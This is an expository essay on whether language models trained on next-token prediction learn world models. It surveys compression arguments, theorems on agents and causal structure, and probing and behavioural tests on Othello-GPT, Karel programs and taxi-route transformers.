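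### Prediction as compression

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The best possible prediction of a text requires knowing what generates the text.
2. Training pushes a network towards the best possible prediction.
3. A general rule takes less space to store than a long list of cases, so a network of limited size will tend to store the rule.

The third premise relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a predictor gives the next token a probability p, a standard coding method can store that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. A token predicted at 50 per cent takes about 1 bit, and one predicted at 99 per cent takes about 0.014 bits. The total for a text is the training error in different units, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Recovering the text also requires the predictor, so its length must be added to the total.

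Adding binary numbers shows how quickly a list of cases becomes too long. There are 64 pairs of three-digit binary numbers, and each sum fits in 4 bits, so a table of all the sums takes 256 bits. For ten-digit numbers the table takes about 11.5 million bits, and for twenty-digit numbers about 23 trillion, so a network that adds twenty-digit numbers reliably can't be using a table. The procedure of adding column by column and carrying stays the same length however many digits the numbers have.

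But compression favours short rules, and the shortest rule that fits may not be the mechanism, as the copying rule shows for three-gear chains. Training also only reduces the prediction error and doesn't measure the length of the network's solution, so any preference for short rules has to come from the network's limited size or its inductive bias.

The first premise is too strong as well. The training error depends only on the probabilities a network assigns, so to predict as well as possible, the network only has to distinguish situations that lead to different continuations. For example, a network trained on records of a board game could treat positions with the same legal moves as one. Whether prediction forces a network to learn a mechanism depends on how many situations the text covers and how much they differ. Several theorems make versions of this idea precise.

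### What an agent's choices reveal

Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem", published in 1970, shows that under strong assumptions a controller's action depends only on the state of the system. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets that condition, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it for that claim.

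Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a stronger result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* about an agent whose payoff depends on its decisions and the environment. If the agent keeps making nearly the best decision after a wide range of changes to the environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's causal structure.

A betting game shows how the proof works. A sealed gearbox has an input gear and an output gear, and a loose part inside sometimes adds a gear to the chain, so the output's direction is uncertain. The agent can't see either gear, but it bets on the output's direction and wins 1 if it is right. It always knows what changes a researcher has made to the box. The researcher wants to find p, the probability that the output turns clockwise when someone sets the input clockwise.

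The researcher announces a lottery. With probability q, the researcher will set the input clockwise, and otherwise will disconnect the output and turn it anticlockwise by hand. The output then turns clockwise with probability qp, so the best bet is "clockwise" when qp is more than one half and "anticlockwise" when it is less. As q rises from zero, the agent's bet switches at

q = 1/(2p)

If the switch comes at 0.625, then p is 0.8. A similar lottery with the input set anticlockwise might give a probability of 0.2 that the output turns clockwise. The two probabilities differ, so the input influences the output. A third lottery, in which the researcher leaves the input alone, shows how often the input turns clockwise by itself.

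A researcher can still estimate p from the decisions of an imperfect agent. If the agent's expected winnings may fall short of the best by up to 0.05, it may switch a little early or late, and the estimate lies between 0.76 and 0.84. In the general theorem, too, the error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't affect the environment and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The agent must also perform well under every change that fixes, shifts or adds noise to a variable, and under every random mixture of such changes. Under these conditions, except in some finely balanced cases, its decisions are enough to identify the causal relations among all the variables that affect the payoff, including ones it can't observe.

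The assumption that an agent bets correctly after every possible intervention is demanding. Such an agent can already answer many questions about interventions, so it is not very surprising that its bets contain causal information. More surprisingly, its bets on a single payoff also reveal how the hidden variables affect one another.

The theorem shows what a robust agent must have learned, but not that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn the causal model if its training data don't determine the causal structure. For instance, a classifier may learn exactly how often each label occurs with each set of features, but from data that don't show whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. It then has no basis for adjusting its predictions when one of them changes.

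The theorem can cover text prediction, because Richens and Everitt include generative tasks as long as the output doesn't enter the training data. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* cites an extension to tasks in which the agent's decisions do affect the environment. But a low error on ordinary text shows only that a language model does well under unchanged conditions, which is not enough for the theorem to apply.

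### Long goals need a simulator

A second theorem concerns new goals in an unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then return". For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

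√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on finding the point where a choice switches. Suppose that pulling a lever engages a gear 70 per cent of the time. The agent can aim to engage the gear either at most r times in 100 pulls or more than r times, and its actions show which goal it is pursuing. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" while r is below 70 and "at most r" once r reaches 70. The switch shows that the probability is about 0.7, even if the agent never states a probability.

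The formula implies that a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 steps reveals this probability to within about 0.065. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate reveals it to within 0.092, or about 0.009 with goals of up to 10,001 steps. Very rare outcomes are an exception, because an imperfect agent can do well without learning how rare they are. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average.

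They also proved that an agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals it must reach in a single step. To engage a gear on the next pull, for example, an agent only has to know which of two levers works more often. It chooses the same lever whether the two work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 20 and 10 per cent.

The world model in this theorem is a simulator, which contains less information than a causal model. If two meshing gears always start moving at the same moment, the probabilities of the next state don't show which one drives the other. An agent can plan with those probabilities as long as the machine stays the same, but not after someone moves the motor from one gear to the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability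 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state.

The theorem adds little when applied to text, because a good next-token predictor is already a model of how texts continue. The dispute is about whether it also models the mechanisms the texts describe. The theorem is more informative about a language model that reliably completes long tasks in an environment such as a computer system.

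### When hidden variables are the cheapest solution

Neither theorem explains why training would lead a network to a world model. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) offer an explanation based on inductive bias in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* Networks tend to settle on simple functions, so they ask when the simplest solution involves the hidden variables behind the data.

Take three wheels in a row. Either teeth or a belt links each wheel to the next. We can write clockwise as +1 and anticlockwise as −1, and likewise a belt as +1 and teeth as −1. The network observes the three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃. The hidden variables are the direction of the first wheel and the kind of each link. Since teeth reverse the direction and a belt keeps it,

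first link = w₁w₂ and second link = w₂w₃

Any function of variables that are each +1 or −1 can be written as a weighted sum of products like these. The function's degree is the number of variables in the longest product in that sum, which Zhang and colleagues use as their measure of complexity.

Now suppose the network has to compute the machine's weight, noise, repair cost and other quantities that are each a sum of one contribution per link. Each task has degree 2 if the network solves it directly from the directions. If the network first computes the hidden variables, each task has degree 1, but computing those variables adds 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 to the total degree.

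| Number of tasks | Total degree, each solved directly | Total degree, using hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 25 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single task, a direct solution is never more complex than one that uses an intermediate representation. With many tasks, sharing a representation reduces the total complexity if it simplifies enough of them.

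The shared representation won't necessarily contain the true hidden variables. A scrambled version of them makes some tasks harder and others easier, and these effects cancel if every possible task is equally likely. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables are even slightly more common, using the true variables makes tasks easier on average. As the number of tasks grows, the simplest solution then recovers every hidden variable, though it may change their order or swap their two values. In the example, it might encode a belt as −1 and teeth as +1.

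Zhang and colleagues note that predicting text resembles performing a very large number of tasks, which makes this result the most encouraging of the three for the argument from compression. But the theorem assumes that training finds exactly the simplest solution, that the observed data fully determine the hidden variables, and that some tasks require predicting a hidden variable directly. The network must also be designed so that functions that are simple in the tasks are simple for it to represent. When Zhang and colleagues changed some components of a transformer to suit the equations of motion, its error on unfamiliar thrown and colliding objects fell by more than half, although both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. The theorem also covers only the state of the system, not causal relations between the hidden variables or what happens when someone changes one of them.

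### Rules that agree on the training data

Binary addition also illustrates the case against the argument. Lopez-Paz points out that a network that adds three-digit numbers perfectly may fail on four-digit ones. Even if it has learned to carry, it may carry correctly through three columns and then do something arbitrary in the fourth. Compression gives little reason to expect the network to generalize, since the table of three-digit sums takes only 256 bits and a procedure for exactly three columns doesn't need an instruction to keep going. Of the 256 pairs of numbers with up to four digits, 192 never appeared in training, so the training error doesn't depend on how the network adds them.

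Networks can also learn something between a lookup table and the general rule. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026), a transformer learned to classify data containing an irrelevant offset. It was right about 78 per cent of the time with offsets like those in its training data, but only about 64 per cent when they were three times as large. The correct formula subtracts the offset, whatever its size. The network had apparently learned an approximation that worked only near its training examples.

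A good score for prediction may not even identify the more accurate of two models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, trace this to confidence. The usual error punishes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose three models predict the direction of the last gear:

| Model | Correct answers | Confidence in each answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
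| Confident | 80% | 99% | 0.93 |
| Hesitant | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

The confident model is the most accurate but has the highest error. At that level of confidence, it would have to be right about 86 per cent of the time to match the hesitant model's error.

Veličković and colleagues looked for this effect in a transformer trained to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contain an odd or even number of ones (their parity). They saved a copy of the network every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, copies with lower error tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between error and accuracy. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with lower error tended to be less accurate, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest errors. This undermines the inference that a model that predicts well has learned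 a general rule, but it doesn't show that models never learn one.

They also proved that a network can make a mistake even when its average error is very low. Their theorem covers the basic design of most current language models and relies on the fact that changing one token in a long enough input barely changes such a network's output. If the network confidently copies a very long string of zeros, it will also write all zeros when the last digit should be a one. Because only one digit is wrong, the average error per token still approaches zero as the string grows, and so does the training signal that might correct the mistake. Gear chains are just as sensitive to small changes as this copying task, since adding one gear to a chain of a thousand reverses the direction of the last gear.

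### The octopus and the fiction machine

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more general argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which relates language to something outside it.

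The argument is stronger about what words refer to than about mechanisms. Suppose the islanders write only about gears. If someone swapped "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" in every message, all the patterns would stay the same, because the rule that touching gears turn opposite ways treats both directions alike. The octopus therefore can't know which way a "clockwise" gear turns. But it can learn that rule, and also that three gears in a ring, each touching the other two, can't turn. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has the same gap, since it recovers hidden variables without determining which value is which.

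The bear raises a separate problem because the messages contained nothing about fighting with sticks. An islander who has also never read about it can pick up the sticks and experiment, but the octopus can't. Like the network that has seen only three-digit numbers, the octopus has seen too narrow a range of examples, and more varied messages would reduce the problem.

Léon Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf question whether text describes the real world. *Borges and AI* (2023) compares a perfect language model to Jorge Luis Borges's library of all possible books, where nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false. *The Fiction Machine* (2025) describes language models as machines for writing coherent stories that need not be true. A model has to keep track of what makes sense in the story, but it takes only some of its facts from the training data and invents the other details so that they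 are plausible.

This exposes a gap in the first premise. The immediate source of a sentence about gears is a writer, who may be wrong about gears. A caption for one of the locked three-gear logos that Matsumoto and Segerman mention will probably describe the gears as working smoothly together, and a good predictor should assign that description a high probability. To predict both that caption and an engineer's report, a model needs to represent what different writers believe. Representing how gears work helps it predict the report, but favoring the engineer's account does not generally reduce the training error.

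Bottou and Schölkopf don't regard storytelling as a defect, though. They argue that people understand why a battle was won or lost by imagining what would have happened if the general had chosen differently or the weather had been better, and that people draw on what they have read, including fiction, to imagine this. A coherent story about a changed machine likewise requires some grasp of what the change would do.

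### Text that records experiments

Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal modelling, argued that learning from passive data has fundamental limits. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie described a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: observing, intervening, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They wrote that machine learning had not got past the first. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023), Mackenzie asked Pearl whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his assessment. Pearl accepted that text offers a way round the limit, because it can already contain causal information. In *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, he similarly grants that language models can learn from the causal models in human writing.

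In Wentworth's gearbox example, if nobody flips the switch, measurements of the crank and wheel contain no information about it. But a text about the gearbox might include the maker's manual, or a repair log noting that the wheel stopped when someone flipped the switch. A language model processes the log entry as an ordinary sequence of tokens, but the entry records the result of an intervention. A model that predicts such entries well has learned something it could not have learned from any number of passive measurements.

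A model that predicts text well might still have learned only the sentences. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, 2023) conjectures that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are repeating causal facts that occur together in their training text. A model could complete "meshing gears turn in opposite" with "directions" and still fail to work out that three gears meshed in a ring cannot turn. Pearl's concession therefore removes an argument that language models cannot learn mechanisms, but doesn't show that they do. Evidence that they do has to come from cases where repeating text doesn't help, such as questions about machines that no text describes.

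### Whether enough data covers everything

No body of text can include every kind of situation, so the common reply to all these objections, that with enough text nothing remains out of distribution, can't be literally right. Ten gears, for example, form 45 pairs. If each pair may either touch or not, there are about 35 trillion layouts, and even if flat gears can't realise all of them, no library describes more than a tiny fraction.

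A better reply is that varied data make shortcuts fail. A few thousand layouts that include rings, gaps and belts would rule out the copying and parity rules, and the contact rule would be the shortest one left. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) examines a simple case. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If the useful earlier token is nearly always in the same position, a network can learn to copy from that position instead. Which of the two it learns depends on how diverse its training data are.

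The amount of data matters less than whether the data include cases where the competing rules disagree. A million more logos would not help with locked rings. Ordinary training also mixes data from all its sources, the practice that invariant risk minimization tried to replace. People rarely write down what everyone can see, so some informative cases may be scarce in even the largest text datasets. Sutskever himself told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

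### Learning from consequences

Developers now often also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers or actions that succeed. A comment on *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong post, contrasts people, who can learn about causes by running their own trials, with ChatGPT, which acquired both its knowledge and its decision-making by imitation. Reinforcement learning narrows that difference. For example, a model that operates Wentworth's gearbox can flip the switch and observe that the wheel stops. Because the model controls when the switch is flipped, the result is not confused with the effects of other causes, as it can be in passively collected data.

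Training on long tasks also brings a model closer to the conditions of the theorem about general agents. If each task ends after one action, the model may need to know only which action works best. But the tasks also have to be varied. If a model is rewarded only for predicting or building open chains, the parity rule is enough to earn every reward.

Tools help in another way. A language model with only the parity rule could write a short program that lists which gears touch, applies the contact rule to each pair and reports a contradiction for a ring of three. The model would have to know the contact rule well enough to write it down, but the program would handle applying it reliably to a hundred gears in a row. Together, the model and the program might meet Freeborn's conditions for understanding gear trains, even if the network alone would not. The model would still have to describe the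 layout correctly to the program and notice when the problem involves a belt.

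## Evidence from board games and street maps

Board games and street maps make good test cases because researchers can write down every state and every rule and compare them with what a network has learned. Most of the experiments use Othello, the game in Li's story about the crow. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour each disc is now. For example, a disc that White placed on move 6 may be black by move 11 and white again by move 16.

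### Reading the board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move is one token, such as "E3", and there are 60 possible moves because the four central squares are full from the start. The network received no information about the board, the players or the rules, not even that C4 lies next to B4. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. None of the test games were in this copy's training data, yet its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

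The researchers then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell from the network's activity whether the square was black, white or empty. They tried both linear probes and nonlinear ones, which are small neural networks. The table gives the probes' error rates at the seventh of the network's eight layers. Answering "empty" every time would give an error rate of 47 per cent.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
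|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

To find out whether the network uses the board that the nonlinear probes found, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. Run the network on part of a game and read the board with the probes.
2. Choose one square and decide what it should contain instead, for example a black disc in place of a white one.
3. Change the activity x in small steps that make the probe's reading approach the new content. Each step is x′ = x − α × (the slope of the probe's error at x), where α sets the size of the step.
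4. Do the same in each later layer, since those layers bring back information from earlier moves that the edit did not touch.
5. Compare the moves that the network now predicts with the legal moves on the edited board.

The predictions differed from the correct set of moves by only 0.12 squares on average. Li reports in The Gradient that the edit worked equally well for boards that no game can produce, such as two separate blocks of discs.

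Mitchell was not convinced at first. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains the objection that a nonlinear probe may be powerful enough to compute the board itself. If the network's activity were only a compressed copy of the moves, the probe might learn to replay the game from them, and its success would not show that the network represents the board. The poor results on the untrained network partly answer this objection, because that network's activity also contains information about the moves. But training could have put the list of moves into a more convenient form without turning it into a board. The impossible boards are stronger evidence against the objection, since no list of moves leads to them.

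Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, answered the objection more directly by changing the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move. The labels therefore swap colours whenever the turn changes. Linear probes then recovered the board with more than 99 per cent accuracy from the fourth layer onwards.

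The change of labels matters because a disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe can't combine those two facts, just as no linear function could combine the number of gears in a chain with the direction of the first. The new labels also made editing simpler, because adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity was enough to change a square. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result, failed, and came to find it impressive. Later researchers found linear board representations even in a transformer with a single layer, and Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the finding to other network designs.

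Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, found another way to check whether a probe computes its answers itself instead of reading them from the network. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the resulting grids, but none of the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained network wrote a correct program 92.4 per cent of the time. As the network wrote, the best probe read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle stood in front of it with a combined accuracy of 82 per cent.

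Jin and Rinard then trained new probes to read the states the robot would have passed through if the instructions had meant something else. If the network's activity contained only the text of the program, a probe should learn either set of meanings about equally well. The probes for the altered meanings did worse, so the network had partly interpreted the program itself. There was less evidence that it represented future states. The best probe for the state one step ahead reached 79 per cent accuracy, while knowing the current state and assuming it would not change would give 84 per cent.

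Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets all three conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed. No linear function of the moves gives the discs' colours, the network's output doesn't reveal the whole board, and editing the representation changes the output. The representation is therefore a model of the state, but meeting these conditions doesn't establish whether the network also has the rule by which discs change colour.

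### One rule or hundreds

In 2024 Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and Rager looked for that rule and found what they called a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* gives two of their examples, each carried out by a single neuron:

- If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".
- If B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves, mark B4 as empty.

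The first rule is often right, because a disc on A4 tends to capture along the row. But it fails if the disc captured only along its column and the opponent still holds C4. The network combines many such rules, some of which contradict each other, and the combined result is nearly always correct.

Mitchell compares this to Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' motions. A bag of heuristics can be accurate, but it is hard to use for new questions and would not carry over to a 10-by-10 board, for example. That test is a little unfair, since the larger board would need tokens that the network has never received. A fairer test would measure how many games on the larger board the network needed before it played legally.

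A list of narrow rules can also be exact. In Othello, a move to an empty square is legal if and only if at least one line from that square crosses between one and six of the opponent's discs and ends at one of the player's own. Counting every starting square, direction and length, the board has 960 possible lines of this kind, so a network could store the rule for legal moves without error as 960 separate patterns. Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in the part that processes each move, which is more than enough for these patterns.

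In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the answers to up to four successive questions, such as whether E2 is empty. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing these well-explained neurons with their trees left the network's predictions mostly intact, whereas removing the neurons made the predictions much worse.

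They also tested individual patterns. For each square, they chose two lines that can make a move there legal, for example a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons whose trees matched the diagonal. Away from the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of the positions where the diagonal made it legal, compared with 8 per cent of those where the row did. So the neurons contribute to the patterns their trees describe, but in most positions the network still gave the move a fair probability by some other means. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole game, and don't follow short rules, as one possible explanation.

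These results suggest a limited kind of modularity, since researchers can damage one line of capture and leave another mostly working. But the modules don't match those of the game, which has one capture rule for all squares and directions. If the rules changed so that discs no longer captured diagonally, a programmer would have to edit one line of an Othello program, but many neurons in the network would have to change. Kumar and colleagues would call this a fractured representation. The network's input may be partly responsible, because its tokens carry no geometry and it starts training with no information that a diagonal in one corner resembles a diagonal in another.

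Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied what happens when a move breaks the rules. They distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without capturing anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They first had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 complete games, choosing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. Of these games, 885 were legal throughout, so about 0.2 per cent of all moves were illegal. This rate is higher than the 0.01 per cent that Li and colleagues reported because Li and colleagues counted only the network's top prediction, while random sampling sometimes picks a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

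Cao and colleagues then took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced single moves with illegal ones. A linear probe on the network's activity distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. It classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activity shifts from one move to the next, which tends to be unusually small when a move is illegal. Given one legal and one illegal move, the detector picks out the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activity into many rarely active features.

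It is unclear how much of this reflects the rules themselves. Before each move, the network has already assigned probabilities to the possible moves, so the traces of an illegal move may only show that an improbable token arrived. Cao and colleagues leave open whether these signals affect what the network does next. They also tested the capture rule more directly. They took 1,000 moves that each turned over exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that left that disc alone. The board probe's readings of the disc differed widely after the two moves, so the network does update individual discs according to whether a move captures them.

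### Different routes to the same place

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed a test that needs only a network's outputs, unlike probes, which examine its internals. The test applies to any world that can be described as a finite automaton, which is a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next token. In such a world, two sequences that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, and two that lead to different states must differ in at least one allowed continuation if no states are redundant.

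Suppose a text starts with one clockwise gear and adds gears one at a time to the end of an open chain. The last gear turns clockwise whether the text adds two gears or four. If the rest of the text depends only on that direction, the two versions have reached the same state, and a model should accept the same sentences after either one. If the text adds three gears, the last gear turns anticlockwise, and the model should accept a different set of sentences.

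Testing only a model's next-token predictions can miss serious faults. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that always predicts that all seven columns are available does not track the board at all, yet it is right in more than 99 per cent of states because columns are rarely full. A test must use much longer continuations to expose the fault.

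Their main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real rides, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to simulate traffic, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the transformers predicted were possible, and 97 per cent of the first transformer's routes were the shortest available. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

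| Trained on | Next turn is possible | Probe finds the current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Real differences found | Claimed differences that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The first two columns suggest that all three transformers have a good map, but the other columns suggest that the first two transformers have a poor one. Part of the gap comes from what the transformers learned to predict. A model of shortest routes should give a low probability to a turn that is possible but leads away from the destination, and the test then counts that turn as missing from the model's map.

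The test in the middle column is also strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single mismatch meant the pair failed. If each continuation has 30 turns, a pair has 900 chances to fail, so a transformer could score 0.50 with a mismatch only about once in 1,300 turns. With continuations of one turn, the transformer trained on random walks scored perfectly.

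Two further results confirm the incoherence. The researchers reconstructed the map that each transformer's routes implied, adding a false street only where a route required one. Even for the transformer trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the transformer's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. Occasional errors by a system with the right map therefore cannot fully explain the transformer's mistakes.

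The researchers also tested how the transformer handled detours. At each turn, with some probability, they replaced its choice with another possible turn and let it continue from there. The table shows how many complete routes remained valid.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

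A shortest route in the data has about 40 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of the routes contain at least one. The share of valid routes also fell by nearly a third, which suggests that a single detour usually made the first transformer fail. It had learned a great deal about the routes people should take but much less about what to do after leaving one. A detour is a small intervention in Woodward's sense, because it changes the taxi's position from outside without changing the streets.

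When Vafa and colleagues applied their test to Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on all three measures and kept making legal moves after frequent detours. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for treating identical boards alike, and only 5 per cent of its games remained valid when the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves. Random play leads to positions that good players avoid, where rules of thumb that work in good games can fail. But the random collection is also much larger, with about 24 million games compared with about 133,000 in the championship collection, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to variety.

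Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher interviewed for Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, thinks such models have partial hypotheses about some components of the world alongside shallower heuristics. His view fits the taxi results, where a probe could find the current intersection even in transformers that failed easily when forced to take a detour.

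### What carries over to a new task

Someone who understands a system can usually learn new facts about it from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. The test gives a network a small new task and looks at how the network extends what it has learned to other cases. Despite its name, it does not read the network's activity.

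For Othello, the procedure goes like this:

1. Assign every board a label of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin.
2. Choose 100 sequences of moves and train the network further to give the label of the board that each one leads to.
3. Record the labels that the network gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses, 100 times in all.

The first score measures whether the network gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same board. The second measures whether it avoids consistently giving the same label to sequences that lead to different boards. Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every sequence the same label does perfectly on the first but doesn't distinguish between boards. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative model.

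A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 for respecting the state and 0.624 for distinguishing states. An identical transformer with no previous training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves barely changed the first score and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network does not use the board as the basis for new tasks, although almost all of its top predictions are legal moves. They report similar results for networks trained on planetary orbits.

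The second score has limitations. It treats two boards that differ in one disc as no more alike than two that differ in ten. A network that represents the board square by square tends to give similar boards similar labels, so the score penalises it, while a network that labels unfamiliar boards arbitrarily does better. An untrained recurrent network, an older design, scored 0.990 for distinguishing boards but only 0.228 for respecting them. The test also used a narrow set of positions, all from 210 openings of ten moves that lead to the same board. The researchers chose these so that a network could not score well just by noticing that two sequences contain the same moves in a different order.

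The same paper contains results that favour the trained transformer. On the new task of saying which colour had more discs on the board, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. The trained transformer also did better on two other questions about the board. Training on moves helped with questions that depend on the squares in a simple way, but not with arbitrary labels for whole boards.

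To test whether the network merges different boards that have the same legal moves, Vafa and colleagues then split the second score in two. The transformer scored 0.625 on pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves, so it was more likely to merge boards when their legal moves matched. Four other types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained some networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructed board was often wrong in places but still had exactly the right legal moves.

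If networks only needed the legal moves, it would be puzzling that linear probes can read nearly every square. Some discs have no effect on the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why a network represents them anyway. They distinguish three ways in which training can strengthen a feature at a given point in a sequence:

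- **Direct learning:** the feature improves the prediction of the next token.
- **Pre-caching:** the feature improves the prediction of a later token, because a transformer can look back at its earlier activity.
- **Circuit sharing:** the feature is useful at other points in other sequences, and the network applies the same weights everywhere.

To measure these effects, the researchers trained a transformer on Othello, then repeated the training and recorded how much each source moved the network towards its final representation of each square. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, and positive numbers mean the source helped.

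| Source | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-caching | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

Direct learning doesn't clearly help the network represent squares that don't matter for the next move, but the other two do, especially circuit sharing. A disc in the corner may be irrelevant now, but the weights that track it are useful in other positions. As this account predicts, probes read the relevant squares more accurately than the rest, and the gap widens in the later layers. Rofin and colleagues thus reconcile the two sets of findings. The network represents the whole board, but more robustly represents the parts that affect the next move.

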